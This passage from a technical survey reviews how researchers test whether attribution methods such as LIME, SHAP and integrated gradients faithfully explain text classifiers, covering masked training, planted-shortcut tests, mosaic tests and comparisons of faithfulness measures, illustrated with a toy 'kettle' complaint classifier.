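A remedy that needs less compute is to train the classifier on masked texts once, before testing any explanations. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets and made the classifiers much more robust to missing words.

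Training the classifier with words missing also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues take such changes as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes confidence to an extreme when the classifier has never seen texts with words missing. The scores could also have fallen because this training encourages the classifier to use all the available evidence, so losing a few words should affect it less.

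*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) developed the idea further. Half of each training batch stays intact. In the other half, each text has its own masking rate, between 0% and 100% of its tokens. On 16 data sets, RoBERTa classifiers trained this way did as well on intact texts as ordinary classifiers. When the researchers masked every token, ordinary classifiers did worse than a rule that always picks the most common category, which suggests that they respond arbitrarily to masks. The new classifiers did about as well as that rule. In a statistical test of the networks' internal representations, masked texts consistently resembled the training data only after this kind of training.

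The researchers could then mask tokens in order of importance and measure the fall in accuracy without retraining. On short film reviews, the area between the random curve and the method's curve was 51.6% for leaving out one word at a time and 31.8% for integrated gradients. Much of this area came from the signs of the scores, which show whether a word counted for or against the category. When the researchers ignored the signs and ranked words by the size of their scores, the figures fell to 16.6% and 13.7%.

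Leaving out one word at a time succeeds here even though it gives every word in the kettle message a score of 0, partly because the researchers recompute the attribution after each round of masking. If the first round happens to mask "refund", the next gives "broken" a score of 0.8. The test therefore evaluates a series of attributions, as recursive ROAR does, but a user normally sees only the first.

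The measure now takes little compute, so a program can search for the removal order that scores best. Such a search reached 56.4% on the film reviews. A high score from such a search is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the search chose the explanation for its score.

Madsen and colleagues' classifiers needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and the method depends on models that already have a mask token. The method evaluates the classifier people will use only if its developers trained it this way. Applying it to a classifier already in use produces a substitute, which may rely on different words. For example, a classifier trained on complete messages might use only "refund", while one that often saw "refund" masked would also learn to use "broken". *F-Fidelity* (2024) also relies on fine-tuning, and reports that its method assesses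 explanations better than earlier measures on several kinds of data.

### Removing part of each token

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the classifier unchanged and remove parts of word embeddings rather than whole words. To measure soft comprehensiveness, they set each number in a token's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the token's importance. A token with an importance of 0.4 loses about 40% of its embedding. For soft sufficiency, they keep each number with that probability. They adjust both results for how far the classifier's score falls when every embedding is zero. They also reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, so readers need to check which direction each paper uses before comparing results.

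The two soft measures need no retraining and evaluate the original classifier. They also use the whole attribution, so nobody has to choose how many words to remove. *Noiser*, a 2025 paper on attributions for large language models, uses the sum of the two. However, a token with 40% of its embedding missing doesn't correspond to any word, so the classifier still receives inputs unlike its training data.

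The results also depend on the scale of the attribution. In the smooth version of the kettle classifier, s = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b − ab), if "refund" and "broken" each have an importance of 0.4, then a and b fall to about 0.6 and the score falls by 0.13. If each word has an importance of 0.8, the score falls by 0.51. Soft comprehensiveness before adjustment is therefore four times as high for the second attribution, even though the ranking and proportions are the same.

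Zhao and Aletras support their measures by testing how often each one gives a real attribution a better score than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did this 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. These are clear improvements, but choosing at random would be right half the time.

### Comparing different classifiers

Researchers also use removal tests to argue that one classifier is easier to explain than another. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show why this is unsafe. They masked tokens in order of importance, as ranked by integrated gradients, until the predicted category changed. Their score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens masked, so a text whose category never changes contributes 0.

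BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally good at classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but their faithfulness scores were 30.4 and 11.8. RoBERTa never changed its answer on 86% of the comments, however many tokens the researchers masked, compared with only 9% for BERT.

About 91% of the comments were not toxic, and deleting words from a harmless comment cannot make it toxic. RoBERTa's tendency to keep the same prediction is therefore reasonable, and Crothers and colleagues suggest that its low score may reflect a useful resistance to tampering. They also found that the networks' representations of texts moved further from those of the original data as more words were masked.

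In one of their examples, the classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the three words the explanation ranked highest, lowered this to 72%. As the researchers deleted more of the text, the probability rose to 95%. The explanation had found the words that mattered most, but it got the lowest possible score because the category never changed.

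AOPC has the same weakness, as Edin and colleagues show with two linear models. Each model adds up four features, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. These weights are the correct attributions for both models, yet their comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The second score is higher only because the second model depends mostly on one feature.

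Interactions between words also change the possible scores. For the kettle message, the range depends on whether either word is enough for a complaint or both are needed:

| Order of removal | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| refund, broken, kettle | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| refund, kettle, broken | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| kettle, refund, broken | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The best possible order for the first classifier gets the same score as the worst possible order for the second. Edin and colleagues found differences of this size in real networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the RoBERTa classifier and poor for the BERT one. They identified eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models.

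Their correction is to find the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could get for the text and classifier in question, and then compute

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For both kettle classifiers, the order refund, broken, kettle now gets 1 and the order kettle, refund, broken gets 0.

On longer texts, this correction changed the ranking of classifiers much more than the ranking of explanation methods. For comprehensiveness on news topics, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.25 for classifiers and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues therefore consider the correction unnecessary for only ranking methods on one classifier.

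Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removing the words, which is impossible for long texts. An approximate search using BERT on a fast graphics processor took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. The news classifier needed a search 200 times as wide. The correction also doesn't deal with strange inputs, because the search runs the classifier on masked texts to find the limits.

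### Pruned language models and debiased legal classifiers

Two 2026 studies used these measures to test whether changing a model makes its explanations less faithful. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs less computation to run. Earlier work had found that removing up to a third of a language model's attention layers could cause little loss of accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 layers, one at a time, from five models with 32 or 36 layers. They used eight data sets, including film reviews and tweets, and computed LIME and KernelSHAP attributions for 200 texts from each set.

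Comprehensiveness and sufficiency often got worse as more layers were removed. They also fluctuated considerably while accuracy stayed stable. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can damage interpretability in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal, and recommend that developers measure both interpretability and accuracy.

The study shows that models with the same accuracy can respond differently to missing words. It gives weaker evidence that LIME and KernelSHAP describe the pruned models less accurately, because every pruned model is a new model and the study defines its measures without normalisation. Two of its authors had worked on the normalised version of these measures.

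A change in confidence alone could produce such a result. Suppose pruning changed the kettle classifier's scores from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The rule would be the same, and "refund, broken" would explain it equally well, but the comprehensiveness of that rationale would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Tropeano and colleagues found that pruning often disturbed the match between the models' confidence and accuracy. They also included words from the instructions in the attribution rankings, so some removals may have damaged the question as well as the text.

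El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, studied how to debias a classifier based on LegalBERT. The classifier reads cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which of ten articles the applicant says the state violated. They used 38 pairs of opposite words to build a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about which groups are warm or competent.

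The penalty didn't change the classifier's accuracy or reduce the differences in how it treated demographic groups. But the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs and at all three rationale lengths. The same happened when the researchers shuffled the word pairs so that they no longer represented warmth and competence, so the cause was this type of penalty in general, not the removal of stereotypes. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that a change in explanation scores isn't reliable evidence about fairness, and that auditors have to measure fairness directly.

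That conclusion holds whatever caused the change in sufficiency. Their other claim, that the penalty makes explanations less faithful, is less well supported. The scores show that the words SHAP ranks highest preserve the prediction less well than before when the rest of the document is missing. This would also happen if the retrained classifier spread its reliance over more words, as the first of Edin and colleagues' linear models does, and SHAP described it as accurately as before.

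## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Removal tests infer what a classifier relied on from how it responds to damaged texts. Experimenters can instead set up a classifier so that they already know what it relies on, then check whether an explanation method finds it. The kettle classifier allows this because anyone can compare an explanation with its one-sentence rule. Researchers have looked for ways to get similar certainty about classifiers trained on real data.

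### Classifiers limited to ten words

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they tested it on models simple enough to read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. The correct explanation for each review was the set of words the model had used. LIME could also name up to ten words, and on average it recovered more than 90% of the correct ones.

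This figure measures recall, so it doesn't penalize wrong words. If a tree used three words to classify a review, a list of those three plus seven it ignored would still score 100%.

The models also suited LIME. Logistic regression is linear until it converts its score to a probability, so LIME's linear surrogate has nearly the right form. Both kinds of model ignore word order, so the broken sentences LIME creates by deleting words are less of a problem for them than for a transformer. A transformer can also rely slightly on hundreds of words instead of heavily on ten. The result shows that LIME works when its assumptions roughly hold, but provides little evidence about classifiers for which they don't.

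### Planting a shortcut

Nobody can read off the words that a large neural network uses, but an experimenter can train the network to depend on particular ones. Bastings and colleagues, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with made-up words such as "zeroa" and "onea":

1. Choose a rule, for example that "zeroa" means negative and "onea" means positive.
2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the made-up words at random places, and label each copy by the rule, whatever the rest of the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger. Prepare a test set in the same way, with planted words in every text.
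3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
4. Check that the classifier trained on mixed data gets nearly 100% of the planted test set right, and that the other one does no better than chance.
5. Compute attributions for the classifier trained on mixed data, and see whether the planted words come first.

The checks in step 4 matter because a classifier might not learn the rule, or the texts might contain other clues to the label. In these experiments, the classifiers trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of every planted test set right, and the others got 50%. Learning the rule hardly affected accuracy on ordinary texts.

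Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one word decides the label. In the "token in context" rule, that word counts only if another special word is also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both words must be present and their order decides the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is negative because "zeroa" comes first. For the two-word rules, they also planted single special words in some ordinary training texts without changing the labels.

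They trained BiLSTM and BERT classifiers on short sentences from film reviews (SST-2), on IMDb reviews about ten times as long, and on Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. The table shows precision on the SST-2 sentences, meaning the share of planted words ranked first, or in the top two for the two-word rules.

| Method | BiLSTM, one word | BiLSTM, in context | BiLSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
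|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT but found only about half the planted words for two-word rules on the BiLSTM. Gradient times input did far better on the BiLSTM than on BERT. Success on an easy rule also did not reliably predict success on harder ones. On the BiLSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for single words in all three data sets, but only 0.35 for words in context in the IMDb reviews.

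Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For single words in IMDb reviews, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.99 with the mask token as its baseline and 0.28 with the padding token. For ordered pairs in the same reviews, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.44 to 0.70 when it used 1,000 altered texts instead of 100.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to anyone checking a BERT classifier for simple shortcuts. They note that every result comes from a single training run. The test may also favour the norm, which doesn't distinguish evidence for a category from evidence against it. A signed method can give a planted word a large negative score, as strong evidence against the predicted category, and so rank it last.

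More importantly, none of the three rules includes two words that are each enough to decide the label. The gradients of the smooth kettle classifier vanish in that case, so the near-perfect scores on BERT don't show that gradients are safe from saturation.

### Weaker cues and other rules

Newer experiments have varied both the cue and the rule. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier tests used only extreme shortcuts. They planted one real actor's name only in positive IMDb reviews and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With these names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the classifier learned a strong tendency to follow them, but not an absolute rule. Inserting the name from the negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

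They then checked whether each method gave the bad actor's name a higher score than a random name in the same place. LIME and their own method both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. Their method traces the output of certain attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights within a layer) back to the input tokens. It beat LIME by one measure, but they had designed it after studying how this same network processed these names, so testing it on other shortcuts would be fairer.

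A weaker cue is more realistic, but it also makes the right answer less certain. The classifier still labelled more than half of the positive reviews correctly when they contained the bad actor's name. If the name had little influence on how a review was classified, a faithful method should give the name a low score, but it would do worse on this test as a result.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) includes the kind of rule that Bastings and colleagues left out. The study covers seven recent models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of generating text. The rule, stated in the question, is to mark a routine clinical note as needing immediate attention if it contains a code word such as "velvet". Some versions accept any of two or three words, and others require two words together.

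Delaunay compared KernelSHAP computed on probabilities with KernelSHAP computed on log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can show changes that are hard to see when a probability is close to 1. In his example, removing one of two cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. He also calculated how far the joint effect of each pair of words differs from the sum of their separate effects. For "refund" and "broken" in the kettle message, the difference is 0.8 − (0.8 + 0.8) = −0.8. In the variant that needs both words, it is 0.8 − (0 + 0) = 0.8. This difference therefore distinguishes two classifiers whose Shapley values are identical.

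When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, log-odds recovered the "either word" interactions more reliably than probabilities did, but log-odds were worse for rules that needed both words. Users don't know which kind of rule their classifier follows, so they can't tell which version to trust.

Other evidence suggests that complicated rules are harder to recover. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) used hidden instructions to give language models 14 behaviours, such as oversimplifying certain topics, and tried to recover the rules from the models' output. An existing rule-finding method, RuleFit, ranked the right rule first about 31% of the time, and a version guided by SHAP values did so about 57% of the time. Accuracy fell as the rules became more complex. The models were writing explanations of topics, so the percentages may not carry over to text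 classifiers.

### Knowing the data is not knowing the classifier

Sometimes an experimenter knows which words distinguish the categories but not which words the classifier uses. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in gendered words. In "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat", only "she" and "her" reveal the category, so those two words count as the right answer.

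Wilming and colleagues trained BERT on this task several times, varying how many of its layers could change. The classifiers were about equally accurate, but attributions matched the gendered words better when more layers had changed, especially the embedding layer. The poorer matches could mean that the attribution methods did worse on some classifiers, or those classifiers may have given some weight to words like "cat" because of associations BERT had learned in its original training. A faithful attribution would then include those words and score lower, so a low score on this benchmark is not evidence of unfaithfulness. Wilming and colleagues deliberately chose the gendered words as the standard, and they use mismatches to look for bias in the model.

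*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that a right answer derived from synthetic data may not match what an imperfectly trained model does, so it pairs its data with handcrafted models. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines the right answer as the features that influence the model, even if they are spurious. Tests with planted shortcuts also derive the right answer from the data, but step 4 checks whether the classifier has learned the intended rule.

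### Mosaics of sentences

Planting a shortcut requires training a new classifier. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, devised a test for classifiers already in use. They join two or four texts into a "mosaic", half from a target category and half from others, and ask each attribution method to explain the target category's score. Words that count towards the category should be in the texts that belong to it, and words that count against it should be in the others. The measure is

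TextFocus = correctly placed attribution / total attribution,

where both amounts ignore signs and are averaged over the tokens of each text, so that long texts don't dominate. Random attributions score about 0.5.

Suppose the mosaic joins "refund broken kettle" and "lovely new kettle", and the target is "complaint". A method gives 0.3 each to "refund" and "broken", −0.1 to "lovely", 0.1 to the second "kettle" and 0 to the other words. The absolute values add up to 0.8. Only the 0.1 for the second "kettle" is misplaced, so the score is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88.

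Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers of film sentences, IMDb reviews and tweets labelled with emotions.

| Method | Film sentences | IMDb reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

They conclude that integrated gradients is the best method overall, but it leads clearly only on the tweets. It is barely ahead on the film sentences, and LIME is ahead on the IMDb reviews. This test computes plain gradients as the mean of each token's gradient, which also did badly in the planted-shortcut test. The gradient's norm did best on BERT in that test, but it doesn't suit this one, which depends on signs.

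Texts often contain evidence for categories other than their own, contrary to the premise that evidence for a category lies only in texts of that category. A favourable film review can call the ending dull. If the target category is "negative", a method that correctly reports the effect of "dull" will score lower because the word is in a positive review. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge this. They use only texts that the classifier labels correctly, but those texts can still contain words that support another category. Both leading methods scored lower on the long IMDb reviews than on the short film sentences, and mixed opinions may be part of the reason.

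TextFocus also doesn't measure whether a method finds the right words within a text. For example, the classifier from the month of the defective kettles responds only to "kettle". In a mosaic of "refund broken kettle" and "lovely new toaster", an attribution that credits "refund" and "broken" gets a perfect score because both words are in the complaint, although neither affects the classifier's output.

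A mosaic also differs from the texts these classifiers learned from because it combines contradictory opinions. Mariotti and colleagues built mosaics that repeated one sentence and found that its words ranked in much the same order of importance in every copy. This suggests that position has little effect, but it doesn't show that classifiers treat self-contradictory texts like ordinary ones. A more reassuring check compared a trained network with one that had random weights. Integrated gradients scored 0.91 on the trained network and 0.51 on the random one.

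### Known edits and internal features

An experimenter can also change a text in a known way and check whether the explanation reflects the change. *LIBERTy* (2026) does this for concepts. It generates texts from a fully specified causal model, so it can produce a matching text in which one concept has a different value. It then judges explanations of that concept's influence by comparing them with the resulting change in the classifier's prediction.

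In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) applied known edits to a network's internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. Theirs produced 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. A simple linear classifier, or "probe", predicted the sentiment of film sentences from these features with 76% accuracy, and the researchers used SHAP to explain the probe.

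Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on edits that either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral one. They recorded which features became more or less active, mixed them with randomly chosen features, and checked whether SHAP ranked the changed features higher. The score is the probability that a changed feature outranks a random one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

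They conclude that attribution detects a feature's presence better than its absence, and suggest that a deletion may spread small changes over many features. A simpler possible reason is that SHAP appears to have explained the edited sentence, which no longer contains the deleted word. If "broken" were deleted from "broken kettle", for example, SHAP would be explaining the score for "kettle" and could not be expected to mention "broken". SHAP also gives little credit to a feature that has switched off if it is usually off anyway, as most of these features are.

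In the insertion test, a single ranking of features, averaged over 2,000 sentences, also scored 0.792. The test therefore shows that SHAP can identify features that generally matter for sentiment, but not that it can explain a particular sentence. Randomly chosen features are also an easy baseline to beat, because most of them have nothing to do with sentiment.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also switched off individual features and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. On the edited sentences, the correlation between these effects and the SHAP scores was 0.536 for insertions and 0.254 for deletions. But the SHAP scores were computed for the probe, whereas the effects were measured on GPT-2. For a linear probe, their SHAP values are exact, with each equal to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. A low correlation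 may therefore mean that the probe and GPT-2 use different features, not that the SHAP scores are wrong about the probe.

### When the planted word is not the only cause

A planted word is probably easier to find than ordinary evidence, because it has one meaning, predicts the label perfectly, and has a large effect. Evidence in real texts is often spread over many words whose effects depend on each other. A method that finds planted words may therefore still fail on real evidence, though one that misses them is unlikely to do well there.

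The classifier may also use the planted word together with other words. Most of its training texts are ordinary, so it still learns the usual evidence. Suppose the shop plants "onea" in messages labelled as complaints and "zeroa" in messages labelled as non-complaints, and the new classifier gives 0.9 to any message with "onea", gives 0.1 to any message with "zeroa", and treats all other messages as before. This classifier would pass both checks in step 4.

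In the message "onea refund broken kettle", deleting "onea" leaves the score at 0.9, because "refund" and "broken" are each enough to keep it there. The Shapley values of "onea", "refund" and "broken" are all 0.27, so an attribution that ranks "refund" first is no less faithful than one that ranks "onea" first. But the protocol would give the attribution that ranks "refund" first a precision of 0.

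The remedy is to test only texts in which the planted word contradicts everything else, such as "onea lovely new kettle", where "onea" is the only possible reason for a score of 0.9. Bastings and colleagues ran such a test, with planted words that reversed each text's original label, and got very similar results. So shared credit doesn't seem to have distorted their comparison much, though it could matter more with weaker cues like the actors' names.

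The planted classifier is also never the one that people use. A shop choosing a method for its own classifier has to train a copy with planted words and assume that the best method for the copy is also best for the original. The assumption is more plausible if both have the same architecture, since the best method for BERT was one of the worst for the BiLSTM. It also depends on planting the right kind of rule, so the shop has to guess what fault it is looking for.

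## Why the measures disagree and how to choose among them

A team comparing two explanations of its own classifier usually has no planted word to check them against, so it has to rely on a measure such as comprehensiveness or sufficiency. These measures can rank the two explanations in opposite orders, even when the classifier is simple and the test is run correctly.

### A reversal on one message

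Suppose the kettle classifier also responds to "angry". A message starts with a score of 0.1, gains 0.6 if it contains "refund" or "broken" or both, and gains 0.2 if it contains "angry". The message "angry refund broken kettle" scores 0.9. Here are two one-word rationales for it:

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
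| angry | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Angry" has the better comprehensiveness (higher is better), and "refund" has the better sufficiency (lower is better). Both results are correct. "Refund" produces most of the score by itself, but removing it changes nothing while "broken" is there. Removing "angry" lowers the score slightly, because no other word can replace its effect.

The rankings reverse with two-word rationales. "Refund, broken" has a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.2, while "refund, angry" has 0.2 and 0. The rationale containing "angry" is now worse on comprehensiveness and better on sufficiency.

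Shanklin and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity applies to attributions, which give each word a number. The sum of the removed words' numbers is the predicted fall in the score, and infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls. They constructed a model with four features, and three attributions for it that each rank first on a different measure. This one case proves that reversals are possible, but it doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

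The measures also disagree on trained networks. In one example from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations of a network's decision about the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked the explanation from leaving out single words first and LIME's last. A measure based on how many words must be removed before the category changes ranked LIME's first and the other last.

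### Testing the measures against random explanations

Chan and colleagues tried to find out which measures to trust. They call a measure diagnostic if it tends to rate the more faithful of two explanations as better. Since nobody knows which explanation of a real network is more faithful, they paired random scores with explanations from LIME, gradients, integrated gradients and leaving out single words, and assumed that the random scores were less faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three data sets and two networks, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The table shows how often each measure rated the real explanation as better, and how many runs of the classifier it needed on average.

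| Measure | BERT | CNN | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does the score rise as more important words are added? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of each word's importance with the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the category changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does removing the top word change the category? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

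They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and need few runs. The figures in the last row look very poor because that measure has only two possible results, yes or no. It usually gives both explanations the same result, and a tie counts as a failure. The poor figures therefore don't mean that it usually rates the random explanation higher.

The test assumes that a real method beats random scores. One of the methods averages the entries of each gradient, and it found fewer than half of the planted words on BERT in the shortcut experiments described earlier. If its explanation of a text is no better than noise, a measure that detects this loses a point. Two of the other methods work by removing words, which may favour measures that do the same. Zhao and Aletras's similar count, described earlier, was much less favourable to comprehensiveness, so the result seems to depend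 heavily on the methods, classifiers and texts. A measure that can detect noise may still be unable to rank LIME against integrated gradients, which is what most people want it for.

### Explanations of texts that fool the classifier

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose a test that doesn't remove words. An attacker makes small changes to a text until the classifier changes its answer, for example by swapping in similar words, misspelling words or changing names and numbers. Manna and Sett argue that the classifier must have reasoned differently about the two texts, so a faithful method should explain them differently. They measure the distance between the two rankings of words as

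d = (1 − τ) / 2,

where τ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle texts with different words. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.5 and reversed ones 1.

They tested six methods on film sentences, news topics and tweets labelled for hate speech. These are the results for BERT on the film sentences, with the distances for attacks that swap words:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Distance |
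|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

The plain gradient scores better than gradient times input on the removal tests, but much worse on Manna and Sett's new test. They present it as a necessary test, meaning that a method that fails it is unfaithful, but one that passes may be unfaithful too.

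A faithful attribution probably doesn't even need to pass this test. Suppose a linear classifier adds a fixed amount for each word, and an attacker changes its decision by swapping one word out of 20. The other 19 words contribute what they did before, so a faithful attribution for the original category should barely change and would do badly on the test. If the attribution computed after the swap instead explains the new category, and there are only two categories, every sign flips and the ranking reverses, although the classifier still treats those 19 words the same way.

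Sign flips could account for much of the result. Manna and Sett define importance relative to the classifier's prediction, which the attack has changed, and most of the distances above are well over 0.5. The news data has four categories, so a word that counts against the old category need not count for the new one, and the distances there were smaller for every method except the plain gradient. Random scores would get about 0.5, far better than the plain gradient's 0.17. Integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in every condition, so its rankings before and after the attacks were close to unrelated.

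### Testing measures of written explanations

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a better comparison than random text for written explanations. They edited a language model's knowledge to create two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, the first because its edited facts make her a researcher and the second because its edited facts make her a lawyer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good measure, applied to the first version, should score this explanation above "Rihanna is a lawyer".

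In a test of seven measures on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, no measure beat chance on every task with both models. The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. The most reliable measure paraphrases the model's step-by-step reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight combinations of model and task. No measure beat chance by a statistically significant margin on the multi-step questions.

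Some scores were near zero, again because of ties. One measure replaces the reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of this measure scored the faithful explanation higher in 0.8% of pairs. When Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in the answer's probability instead, it did so in 82.4%. Continuous versions did better than yes-or-no versions in all 16 such comparisons, which is a good reason to use probabilities where a service provides them.

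Another near-zero score comes from the test's design. One measure tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to the same question. Since both explanations lead to the answer no, the observer will nearly always do equally well with either. The related questions used in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could distinguish the two explanations. An observer told that the model takes Rihanna for a researcher could predict its answer to "Is Rihanna a researcher?", while the explanation about a lawyer would lead to the wrong prediction.

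The edits may also have failed. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogies, so the analogy scores are hard to interpret. One measure, which compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation, scored 0.345 with Qwen and 0.898 with Gemma.

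### Three choices inside every measure

All these tests assume that some measures are simply better than others. Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures often disagree because they test different claims. They split each measure into the comparisons it makes, the response it counts as favourable, and the way it combines the results. In their notation,

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν,

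where ν determines which altered texts ω the tester uses, ℓ assesses the classifier's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the assessments, usually by averaging. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of them are:

| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | text without the rationale | score falls | single result |
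| Sufficiency | rationale alone | score stays high | single result |
| AOPC | text without its top words, at several lengths | score falls | average |
| Infidelity | text after chosen changes | fall matches the attribution's prediction | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | text without random sets of words | larger falls go with larger attributions | correlation |

Changing one of the three parts can reverse a ranking. For "angry refund broken kettle", the Shapley values are 0.3 for "refund", 0.3 for "broken", 0.2 for "angry" and 0 for "kettle". Removing one word at a time gives 0.2 for "angry" and 0 for the other words. If the comparisons delete a single word, infidelity (lower is better) is 0.045 for the Shapley values and 0 for the other attribution. If the comparisons use every combination of words equally often, infidelity is still 0.045 for the Shapley values but 0.09 for the other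 attribution, so the Shapley values score better. The classifier, the attributions and the formula are the same in both cases.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements: people might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors, or they might share a requirement that leaves some choices open. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third. All eight measures use the classifier's scores to evaluate an explanation, and rewriting the measures reproduces each one's rankings exactly, so measurement error can't explain the differences. The shared requirement leaves open which claim an explanation makes. As the first section showed, the rationale "refund" is right on one reading and wrong on another.

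Their evidence against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker because their framework allows only measures that use a fixed model's scores. This excludes tests that retrain the classifier, as well as the idea, discussed in the first section, that an explanation should report the steps a program carried out.
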